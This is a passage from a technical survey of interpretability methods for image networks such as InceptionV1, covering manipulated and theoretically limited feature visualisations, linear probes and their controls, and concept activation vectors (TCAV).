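Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined feature visualisations without relying on human judgement. They first showed that adding a small circuit to InceptionV1 could change a unit's visualisation while leaving its response to photographs intact.

Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The goal is a new unit A that behaves like F on photographs but whose picture shows a doughnut. The circuit needs a classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualisation. It also needs a constant k that is larger than any activation of D or F. Three further units then compute

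B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8. For a photograph, E = 1, so B = max(0, −97) = 0 and C = max(0, 8) = 8, and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E = 0, so B = 3 and C = max(0, −92) = 0, and A equals D. Feature visualisation starts from noise and every intermediate image still looks artificial, so E stays at 0 and the gradient flows only through D, the doughnut unit.

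The classifier was a small network that distinguished the two kinds of image with 99.49% accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues gave every class unit in the last layer such a circuit, so that each unit's picture was that of the class 100 places away. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's picture resemble the Mona Lisa by storing the painting in the weights of an extra filter.

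A second way to manipulate the images needs no classifier. Feature visualisation usually drives activations far above the range that photographs produce, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds that range. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Both tricks require access to the network and an intention to deceive, and an auditor who knew what to look for could find the extra parts. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a method that a search for added units would presumably miss. It changes one feature's picture by training the network further, with a penalty that keeps the network's other activations close to the original.

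This work shows that a unit's picture can bear no relation to its behaviour on photographs. A regulator who received a network from a company could not rely on such pictures alone. The work does not show that the Distill pictures are wrong, since nobody tampered with that network.

### Do pictures and photographs activate the same units?

The fooling circuit works because photographs and synthetic images take different routes through the network. Geirhos and colleagues next looked for something similar in an unmodified InceptionV1. They used class units in the last layer because we know what those units should respond to. If the feature visualisation for "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

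One test of feature visualisations computes the rank correlation between two images' activations at each layer. It rescales the correlations so that pairs of photographs from different classes average 0 and pairs from the same class average 1. A good visualisation should score near 1 when compared with photographs of its own class.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the pictures scored near 0, meaning that their activations resembled those of photographs from the right class no more than photographs of unrelated classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether any unfamiliar image would score as low, using photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in those datasets were much more similar to each other than the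 pictures were to photographs, except in the last few layers.

This is the most serious evidence against trusting the pictures, because it concerns an ordinary network. But the comparison matches activations position by position, so a picture that repeats a cat's face all over the image could score low because it activates the right units in the wrong places. Averaging each unit's activations over the grid first would help to distinguish this from activating the wrong units. The test also covers only class units, with ten pictures for each of ten classes, and those pictures depend on the whole depth of the network. It doesn't directly test units such as a curve detector in mixed3b, which has far fewer layers beneath it.

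Passing the test wouldn't prove that a picture is a reliable explanation either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would easily pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Better optimisation can't remove every problem, because even a perfect picture shows only where a function reaches its maximum. Geirhos and colleagues make this precise by assuming that feature visualisation works flawlessly and returns the images with the highest and lowest activation, along with both values. They then ask how well anyone could predict the activation for a new image from these.

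A guess halfway between the two values is never off by more than half the range. Their main theorem is that, for neural networks in general, no method of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same pictures for which the prediction is off by at least half the range.

A function with one input is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the input runs from 0 to 1, and the activation is lowest, 0, at input 0 and highest, 1, at input 1. One such function stays at 0 until the midpoint and then climbs to 1, while another climbs to 1 by the midpoint and stays there. They have the same extremes but differ by 1 at the midpoint, so any single prediction of the midpoint value is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A second theorem shows that the visualisations can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's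 activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Further assumptions about the function help only if they are very strong, for example that it is a straight line with a single input.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not contradict the 82% that people reached in the first human experiment. It allows people's guesses to be right for many units that training produces, particularly when the test photographs come from the two extremes, but it rules out a guarantee based on the pictures alone. Nobody yet knows how to identify in advance the units for which such guesses fail. The theorem gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic pictures, because it also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, which also show only one end of the unit's range.

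The theory suggests that units that behave more linearly should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units and found some support, which they call preliminary. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps of the optimisation were easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36), but a second measure of straightness, based on the whole path, showed no relationship with interpretability.

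Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. A picture is perhaps best treated like a variable name in a computer program. A name such as "wheel_count" helps a programmer follow the code, but it doesn't fully describe what the code does with the variable, and the program runs the same way if the name is wrong. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses and other methods to test them.

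### Newer methods

The 2017 techniques are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines random transformations with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. It applies them to features instead of single units, and finds those features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to identify meaningful directions.

Another method, MACO, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to make the pictures more like photographs. It fixes the strength of every wave in the image at a level typical of natural images and optimises only the waves' positions, known as their phases, so the optimiser can't add extra fine detail to activate a unit. This doesn't guarantee a natural image, because waves with natural strengths and random phases add up to something like cloudy noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025)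 therefore overstates the case when it justifies using MACO on the grounds that it keeps the image within the range of natural images.

*VITAL* (2025) instead optimises an image so that the distribution of its activations inside the network matches that of real photographs. The target network classified VITAL's pictures correctly more often than MACO's, but this test is somewhat circular because VITAL optimises its pictures on that same network. More convincingly, VITAL also did better when CLIP, a separately trained model, judged the pictures, and two studies with human participants favoured it. Those studies tested whether people could connect the pictures with given labels or images, which is easier than predicting what happens when part of a photograph disappears.

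*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises hand-designed constraints because they may introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes a method called EnergyDPS to avoid them. The problem is long-standing. Without constraints, the result is noise, but a constraint that favours realistic images may put a whole dog's face around an eye because faces and eyes appear together in photographs. The picture would be easier to recognise, but it would no longer show whether the unit needs the face to activate.

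## What does a linear probe measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that has access only to one layer's activations. Its result is a number, the classifier's accuracy, whereas feature visualisation produces a picture that someone has to interpret. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe's accuracy measures how easily a linear classifier can read a property from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. The accuracy can also be high for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

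### Fitting the classifier

For D classes, the probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is a list of n activations, W is a table of weights with D rows and n columns, and b is a list of D constants. Each row of W is a direction, so each class score is the strength of one direction in h plus a constant. The "striped or not" probe described earlier is the same thing with two classes.

Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p_y over the training photographs, where p_y is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class. The loss on a photograph is 0.69 if p_y is 0.5 and 4.6 if p_y is 0.01. With 1,000 equally common classes, a probe that guesses by assigning each class the same probability has a loss of 6.9.

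This loss is convex, meaning that its graph is shaped like a bowl. The loss for one photograph is log Σ exp(z_k) − z_y, where z = Wh + b is the vector of class scores. The activations h don't change during the fit, so every score is a linear function of W and b. The first term is a convex function of the scores, and it stays convex after subtracting a linear term and averaging over photographs. A fitting algorithm therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a difference between two layers' probes is unlikely to come from an unlucky starting point. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. If some directions separate the training classes perfectly, scaling up the probe's weights along them always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Stopping early or penalising large weights solves this.

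The probe must not change the network it measures. The simplest way is to run every photograph through the network once, save the activations and fit the probe to the saved values. This is also faster, as Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50 but read the saved activations of 6,000. The other way is to train the probe alongside the network and block its gradient, so that its loss adjusts W and b but nothing below them. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) compared the two approaches on the small images of CIFAR-10. A probe trained alongside the network reached 80.1%, and a new probe on the finished network reached 79.8%.

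### Two hundred million weights

At mixed3a, InceptionV1 produces 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 activations for each photograph. A linear probe that used all of them to predict 1,000 classes would need about 200 million weights. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* lists parameter counts that add up to about 6.8 million for the whole network, so the probe would be about 30 times as large as InceptionV1.

Overfitting is a bigger problem than storage. A linear classifier with n inputs can in general fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to n + 1 photographs. A probe at mixed3a could therefore perfectly fit 2,000 photographs labelled "striped" or "not striped", even if the labels were random. To limit this, researchers reduce the number of inputs or restrict the weights, but each method loses something.

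Averaging each unit over the grid leaves 256 inputs and 256,000 weights, but it discards position. A unit with a value of 10 at one position has the same average as a unit with a value of 1 at ten positions. The averages also don't show whether two units were active in the same place, so a face and a jumble of its parts could give the probe similar inputs. Taking the maximum instead keeps a unit's strongest response but not the number of positions where it was active. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) uses a compromise, shrinking each layer's grid until about 9,000 values remain. For mixed3a, a 6×6 grid would give 9,216.

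Another option is to keep a random subset of the activations, the same ones for every photograph. With 1,000 values at mixed3a, the probe would use 0.5% of the layer, or about four positions per unit, and could easily miss a small object. Keeping the same number of values at every layer also favours small layers. In one of Alain and Bengio's experiments, 1,000 values were a quarter of some layers but only 0.2% of a layer with 426,320. Alain and Bengio saw no fair solution.

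They also considered learning a projection to fewer dimensions, but projecting 200,704 values to 1,000 takes another 200 million weights.

Regularisation keeps all the inputs and penalises large weights. Weight decay, the most common form, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. A unit whose value hardly differs between classes needs a large weight to affect the scores, so the penalty makes the probe rely less on information that the layer encodes only weakly. Penalising the absolute values of the weights instead sets many of them to exactly zero. If two units carry the same information, the probe may give one of them a zero weight, so a zero weight doesn't prove that a unit is irrelevant.

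Two studies can therefore report different accuracies for the same layer without either having made a mistake.

### Accuracy rises with depth

Alain and Bengio mostly trained probes to predict the same classes that the network had learned to predict. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they pooled each channel over the grid and fitted a probe after each of the 16 blocks. The table gives the probes' error rates on the validation photographs.

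| Position | Channels | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls at every step except one, where it rises from 0.76 to 0.77. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable.

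Later probes have more inputs, which may explain some of the improvement. This can't be the main explanation, because the error still falls from 0.77 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, where the number of channels stays at 1,024. The error of 0.99 at the input is also less informative than it looks, because pooling reduced each photograph to three numbers, one per colour.

Alain and Bengio's Inception experiment used Inception v3, not InceptionV1. They attached 17 probes, each using 1,000 randomly chosen activations, and measured the probes' error at four points during training. After about two weeks of training, the error fell almost steadily with depth. They showed these results as colours in a diagram, so there are no exact figures to compare with ResNet-50. The results make a similar trend likely in InceptionV1, but the experiment didn't test it.

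The same trend appeared in earlier work, for labels the network had not been trained on. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), put linear classifiers on successive layers of an ImageNet network and tested them on Caltech-101, a different set of photographs. Accuracy rose from 44.8% at the first layer to 86.2% at the fifth, then changed little.

Alain and Bengio also showed that probes can reveal faults. They built a 128-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, far deeper than the task needs, and added a connection that skipped the first half. The network trained successfully, but probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal, which the training loss alone would not have revealed.

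### Why does a later layer do better with less information?

Each layer of a network computes its activations from those of the layer before, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the image or its label than the earlier layer does. Yet probes on later layers predict the label better than probes on earlier ones.

The pixels of an image may completely determine its class even if a linear classifier cannot identify the class from them. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file's bytes contains everything in the photograph, but a person in danger from the lion could use only the picture.

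A layer can lose information and still help a probe. For example, let a be 1 if the left half of an image patch is bright and 0 if it is dark, and let b be the same for the right half. All four combinations are equally common. The probe must predict whether there is an edge in the middle, which is true when exactly one half is bright.

A linear classifier computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c, which should be positive for an edge and negative otherwise. The scores of the two patches with an edge add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores of the two patches without one. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights classifies all four patches correctly. The fit with the lowest cross-entropy gives every patch a 50% probability of containing an edge.

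Now add a layer with two units:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on this layer can detect edges perfectly. But the layer no longer distinguishes a fully dark patch from a fully bright one, since both give h₁ = h₂ = 0. It has 1.5 bits of information about the patch instead of 2.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantity that captures this difference. For a chosen family of classifiers, usable information is the lowest expected cross-entropy the family can achieve without seeing the input, minus the lowest it can achieve with the input. If the family contains every possible classifier, this equals ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, the loss of a well-fitted linear probe can be used to estimate it. In the edge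 example, the linearly usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit. For 1,000 equally common classes, the lowest loss without the input is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so a probe with a loss of 2.9 would have extracted 4.0 nats of usable information.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but only their new quantity violates it. The inequality still holds for mutual information because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, computing a feature makes existing information more usable without creating any.

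The same distinction limits what a failed probe can show. A linear probe would fail on a and b, even though the two together determine the answer. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore calls a negative result weak evidence that the information is absent.

Linear classifiers are still of particular interest because every filter in the next layer of InceptionV1 starts by computing a weighted sum of activations. If a linear probe can detect a property at one position, a single filter there could detect it too. The match is less close for a probe on averaged activations, because only the final layer of InceptionV1 works on averages over the whole grid. Testing whether the network uses a property requires an intervention.

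### The auxiliary classifiers

InceptionV1's training included classifiers attached to two intermediate layers, mixed4a and mixed4d. They predicted the same 1,000 classes as the final layer, so they resemble probes, but they differ in structure and purpose.

At mixed4a, the auxiliary classifier averages activations over 5×5 windows, which reduces the grid from 14×14 to 4×4 positions with 512 channels each. A 1×1 convolution reduces the 512 channels to 128. A fully connected layer then combines the resulting 2,048 values into 1,024 units, and a final linear layer produces the class scores. A ReLU follows both the convolution and the fully connected layer, so the classifier is nonlinear. It has about 3.2 million weights, nearly half as many as the network, whereas a linear probe on averaged activations at mixed4a would have 512,000.

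Szegedy and colleagues added the auxiliary classifiers to change the network. They worried that gradients would not propagate well through so many layers, and they wanted the middle layers to be better at telling classes apart. During training they multiplied each auxiliary classifier's loss by 0.3 and added it to the main loss, so the layers up to mixed4a learned from three losses, and mixed4b to mixed4d from two.

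Alain and Bengio regarded linear separability in the middle of a network as a by-product of training the last layer. In InceptionV1, the auxiliary classifiers also directly trained mixed4a and mixed4d to make the classes easy for a small nonlinear network to read, which may have made them easier for a linear probe to read too. If a class probe did well at mixed4a, the auxiliary classifier might be part of the reason. Probing the same layer in a copy of the network trained without auxiliary classifiers would show how much they contributed.

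### Untrained networks and raw pixels

A probe can succeed because of the network's architecture alone. Alain and Bengio attached probes throughout a small, untrained convolutional network for handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers, and the largest drop came at the first ReLU. A researcher who found 98% accuracy in a trained network without checking the untrained one might credit training with all of it.

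Random weights can help because a ReLU turns random mixtures of pixels into new features, some of which happen to be useful, as h₁ and h₂ were for edges. Random mixtures without a ReLU don't help, because a linear probe on them is still a linear function of the pixels.

Amid, Anil and colleagues tested this on the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022). They replaced the 3,072 colour values of each image with the outputs of 3,072 untrained networks, one number from each, so a linear classifier had as many inputs as before. The classifier did better on these outputs than on raw pixels for every network architecture they tried, while random linear mixtures of the pixels gave no improvement.

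*Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* reports the ImageNet accuracy of linear classifiers on five successive stages of an untrained ResNet-50: 9.6%, 13.7%, 12.0%, 8.0% and 5.6%. Guessing would get 0.1% right, so linear classifiers can identify some images even from untrained layers, but accuracy falls after the second stage. In Alain and Bengio's trained ResNet-50, accuracy kept rising, to 69% after the last block. The two studies prepared the activations differently, but a gap this large must come mostly from training.

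These comparisons matter more for some properties than for others. A probe for "mostly green" might do almost as well on raw pixels as at mixed4c, and then we would learn little about InceptionV1 from its success. A probe that identifies a dog's breed well at mixed4c would probably do much worse on raw pixels or untrained layers.

### Arbitrary labels

A probe with many weights may memorise its examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this using ELMo, a language model. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict arbitrary tags, with each word in the vocabulary assigned one tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. Because these tags are arbitrary, a probe can predict them only by learning which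 tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the arbitrary tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorising. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help.

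Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe guess their part of speech. An untrained version of the network reached 96.3%, so judging by accuracy alone, training would seem to have added almost nothing to the second layer, but the untrained network's selectivity was only 20.6.

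Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a simpler control, but it tests for errors in the experiment. No rule connects the shuffled training labels to the shuffled test labels, so even a probe that memorises its training set should score at chance on new examples. A higher score probably indicates an error, such as the same image appearing in both sets. *To See or To Please* (2026) used this check on probes that detected whether a vision-language model had received the real image. The real labels gave an accuracy of at least 99% at the best layer, while random labels gave average accuracies of 47.8% to 48.6% in the three models tested, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

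The closest equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's test for InceptionV1 would be to divide the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two arbitrary groups and train a probe to tell which group a new photograph belongs to. The probe might do very well at mixed5b, because that layer has 1,024 averaged activations, and if each class formed a tight cluster, a linear classifier could generally separate the clusters into any two groups. A probe for "animal" could succeed the same way, by combining what distinguishes hundreds of separate species, even if the layer had no direction for animals in general.

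However, high accuracy on arbitrary labels can also come from the layer's activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags, although other tests had suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for such a score. If the activations make a word or class very easy to recognise, even a simple probe can learn arbitrary labels for it, so the control result also depends on the layer.

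*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that doesn't need a separate control task. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A large probe that memorises its examples scores badly because its description is long.

### New photographs and new kinds of photograph

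A probe on the 512 averaged activations at mixed4c can usually fit any yes-or-no labelling of 513 photographs, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new photographs. When a probe works on single positions, all 196 activation vectors from one photograph should go into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring vectors depend on such heavily overlapping parts of the photograph that splitting them would let the probe train on near copies of its test examples.

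A probe can pass a test on new photographs from the same collection without detecting the intended feature. If all the striped objects in the collection were photographed outdoors, for example, the probe could detect grass instead of stripes. *Excess Separability* recommends comparing a probe with the strongest classifier that uses only superficial differences between the two sets of examples, which for photographs might be colours and brightness. Fitting the "animal" probe on some species and testing it on others would show whether it depends on recognising individual classes.

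Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend reporting control tasks and comparing probes with ones trained on random representations. They also advise refitting probes with different random seeds and data splits, and looking at the trend across layers as well as the best score. These checks matter most when two layers have similar scores.

### What a nonlinear probe can compute for itself

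In the edge example, a linear probe on a and b fails. A nonlinear probe with two hidden units could succeed by computing max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a) itself. Its success would show that a and b determine whether there is an edge, but the network might never have computed whether there is one.

InceptionV1 itself is a more extreme case. The layers from mixed3b to the class scores form a nonlinear classifier that takes mixed3a's activations as input, so a nonlinear probe at mixed3a with the same structure could classify images as accurately as the whole network. That accuracy would not show how much of the computation needed for classification is complete by mixed3a. The same argument applies to the pixels, since the whole of InceptionV1 is a nonlinear probe on them.

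Linear probes avoid much of this problem, but they can also miss information that the activations contain. In a second task, Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. The simplest probe, which multiplied pairs of activations but had no hidden layer, reached 89.0% accuracy, and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. Some of that gap might reflect memorisation, but nonlinear probes remained more accurate after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. They concluded that the simpler probe couldn't extract some of the grammatical information in ELMo.

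Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use probes with several layers, partly because fitting them is no longer a convex problem, so a poor result could come from a bad fit as well as from the activations. Barez and colleagues also prefer the simplest adequate probe and advise caution when only a nonlinear one succeeds. A useful check in that case is to fit the same nonlinear probe to an earlier layer or to the pixels. If it does equally well there, the probe itself, rather than the network, is probably doing the computation.

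## What have linear probes found in InceptionV1's layers?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) contains the most detailed probing of InceptionV1. Kim and colleagues fitted linear probes for everyday concepts, such as "red" or "striped", at different depths of the network. Probes for colours did well at every depth, while probes for objects and people did better in later layers. Kim and colleagues then used each probe's direction to estimate whether a concept raises the score of a class, for example whether stripes make the network more likely to classify an image as a zebra. The estimates mostly agree with common sense, and a 2025 study got similar ones with a simpler method. But the estimates describe only tiny changes to the activations, and they depend heavily on which photographs represent the concept.

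### From photographs to a direction

To test the concept "striped", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, then fits a linear probe that separates the two sets by their activations at one layer. The probe's weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is this vector scaled to length one and pointing towards the striped examples.

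Because examples define the concept, researchers can test concepts that have no label in the training data. Kim and colleagues tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, using photographs from Broden, ImageNet, a face database and an image search engine. One of their concepts, "Siberian husky", is an ImageNet class, although they write that none of the concepts was among the networks' class labels.

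The classifier has a separate weight for every unit at every position, so v has 200,704 entries at mixed3a and 7 × 7 × 1,024 = 50,176 at mixed5b. Some of the CAVs used only 30 photographs of the concept. With so few examples and so many weights, only the accuracy on new photographs is informative. Kim and colleagues held out a test set one third the size of the training set. If there were also 30 random photographs, the test set would contain 15 photographs, and a single mistake would change the accuracy by almost 7 percentage points.

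They also checked the directions by eye, sorting other photographs by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. The top three necktie pictures for a "model women" CAV showed women wearing neckties, and the top three stripe pictures for a "CEO" CAV showed pinstripes. The second result shows that a CAV picks up whatever tends to accompany the concept in the example photographs, such as the suits that chief executives wear.

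### Which concepts can a probe read at which depth?

The CAV classifiers were highly accurate throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, while their accuracy for more abstract concepts, such as objects, rose in later layers. Kim and colleagues published these accuracies as curves without a table of values, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its size. They do not say which network the curves describe, but it is very likely InceptionV1, the only one in which they tested every layer.

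Their summary leaves out textures. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a different network, ResNet-50, probes could detect the largest share of textures in the third of its four blocks. Individual textures differed a lot. Measured over the whole of training, "wave" was the easiest texture to detect in the first block but ranked only 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top in all four. InceptionV1 may well have a similar peak in its middle modules, but this experiment didn't test that.

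Kim and colleagues treat the accuracies as a rough guide to where the network learns each concept. This is doubtful for colours, since a probe could detect them from the raw pixels. The rise in accuracy for objects and people is more convincing, although the study reports no comparison with an untrained network.

The random photographs are another weakness. Texture images are often close-ups that fill the frame, while random photographs have objects and backgrounds, so a classifier could separate the two sets without using stripes. Kim and colleagues partly solved this with relative CAVs, which separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones. Anything the texture images share no longer helps the classifier.

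### From a direction to a score

High accuracy shows that a concept is readable at a layer, but not that it affects the answer. To connect the two, Kim and colleagues ask what happens to a class score if the activations move slightly in the direction of the concept. Let a be all the activations at one layer and h_k(a) the score before softmax, or logit, that the remaining layers compute for class k. The sensitivity of class k to the concept, for one photograph, is

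S = lim (ε→0) [h_k(a + εv) − h_k(a)] / ε = ∇h_k(a) · v

The gradient ∇h_k(a) lists how fast the logit changes with each activation, and its dot product with v is the sum of these rates weighted by the components of the CAV. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.5, −0.2), then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. If the gradient for another is (0.1, −0.3), then S = 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18, and the same step lowers it. The gradients differ between photographs because the later layers are nonlinear.

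The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = (images of class k with S > 0) / (all images of class k)

If S is positive for 40 of 50 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of S, so it measures how consistently a concept raises the logit, not how much. A concept that raises the logit by a negligible amount in every photograph scores 1, while one that raises it a great deal in 60% of them scores 0.6. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of S instead.

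At mixed5b, a single CAV can only score exactly 0 or 1. Between this layer and the logits, InceptionV1 only averages each channel over 49 positions and applies a linear layer. Raising one activation of channel c by 1 therefore changes the logit of class k by w_kc/49, where w_kc is the final layer's weight, so S is the same for every image. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point this out for ResNet-50 in *Explaining Explainability* and leave out its last convolutional layer for this reason. An intermediate score at mixed5b can come only from averaging over several CAVs, and it is the fraction of CAVs, not of images, with a positive S.

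### Ruling out chance

A linear classifier trained to separate two sets of random photographs will also find a direction, and that direction will have a TCAV score. To filter out such meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues refitted each CAV many times, typically 500, using the same concept photographs but new random ones. They then used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5, the score they expected from a direction unrelated to the class. At mixed4a, for example, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

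For a more direct comparison, Nicolson and colleagues fit a second group of CAVs that each separate one set of random photographs from another. They then test whether the concept's scores differ from this group's. The scores of random CAVs often average close to 0.5, but this test doesn't assume that they do.

Passing either test is only modest evidence. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 would count as significant even though the concept lowers the logit in almost half of the photographs. Every run also uses the same concept photographs. If all the striped examples happen to show animals, all 500 CAVs may partly point towards "animal", and the test won't detect it.

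### Zebras, fire engines and dumbbells

Kim and colleagues applied the method to every module of InceptionV1 and to the last three layers of Inception v3. They discuss the two networks together, so it isn't always clear which one a result came from, but the zebra result is from InceptionV1. Among the CAVs that passed the test, "striped" was always the most important of the textures they compared.

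Some other findings, for one or both networks, also match what people would expect, such as the relevance of red to fire engines and of Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Others point to biases in the training photographs. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the networks were sensitive to CAVs for race when classifying "ping-pong ball". The signal for race grew stronger towards the output, while textures already had an influence in earlier layers.

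When Google generated images of dumbbells from noise in 2015, the dumbbells had arms attached, which suggested that the networks associated arms with dumbbells. With 30 photographs per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" was more important to the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried. Because their CAV came from photographs of arms rather than from noise, the agreement between the two methods makes it more likely that the arms in Google's images reflected something the networks respond to. But photographs of arms also contain skin and often the rest of a person, and the CAV may include those as well.

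Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the test on every module of InceptionV1 in 2025, with a cheaper way of finding the direction. Instead of training a classifier, they take the average activations μ_c of the concept photographs and subtract the average over all photographs, concept and random together. If both sets have the same size, the overall average is (μ_c + μ_r)/2, where μ_r is the average for the random set, so the direction is simply

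v ∝ μ_c − μ_r

Fisher's linear discriminant, a method for separating two groups, instead uses Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r), where the matrix Σ describes how the activations vary within each group. If all activations vary equally and independently, Σ⁻¹ only rescales the vector, so the two directions are the same. Real activations don't meet this condition, but in eight other networks the shortcut of using μ_c − μ_r alone was about as accurate on average as a trained classifier, and 46 times faster where both could be timed. It can still fail badly in individual cases. At one layer of a vision transformer, it reached only 55% for one concept, while the trained classifier reached 95%.

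On InceptionV1, the trained classifiers and the shortcut led to the same conclusions:

| Class | Concepts compared | Most influential |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | polka-dotted, striped, zigzagged | striped |
| Ladybird | polka-dotted, striped, zigzagged | polka-dotted in early modules, joined by striped in later ones |
| Ladybird | red, yellow, blue, green | red |
| Fire engine | red, yellow, blue, green | red |
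| Police van | red, yellow, blue, green | blue |

Ladybirds are not obviously striped, and Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that the blades of grass in many ladybird photographs explain the link between ladybirds and the CAV for "striped". If so, the CAV responds to thin parallel lines of any kind, and its name is misleading.

Both studies show the InceptionV1 scores only as bar charts. Schmalwasser and colleagues give exact values for Inception v3, where an automatic procedure chose the concepts by cutting up photographs of the class. The most important concept for "zebra" scored 0.68 with the shortcut and 0.66 with a trained classifier. The fourth most important scored 0.59 and 0.56. The differences between the two concepts are smaller than the labels "important" and "unimportant" suggest.

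The repetition is good evidence that the InceptionV1 results don't depend on one way of fitting the direction. It may also have used different weights. Kim and colleagues probably worked with Google's network, since they use Distill's layer names and thank Mordvintsev for code. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe theirs only as a GoogleNet trained on ImageNet.

### Captions written into photographs

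Nobody knows for certain how much InceptionV1 relies on stripes, so agreement with common sense is a weak test of TCAV. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case where they could estimate the right answer independently. They wrote captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one version of the dataset, every caption named the correct class. In others, some captions were random words, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. They trained four networks, whose architecture is not named, on versions with different shares of wrong captions.

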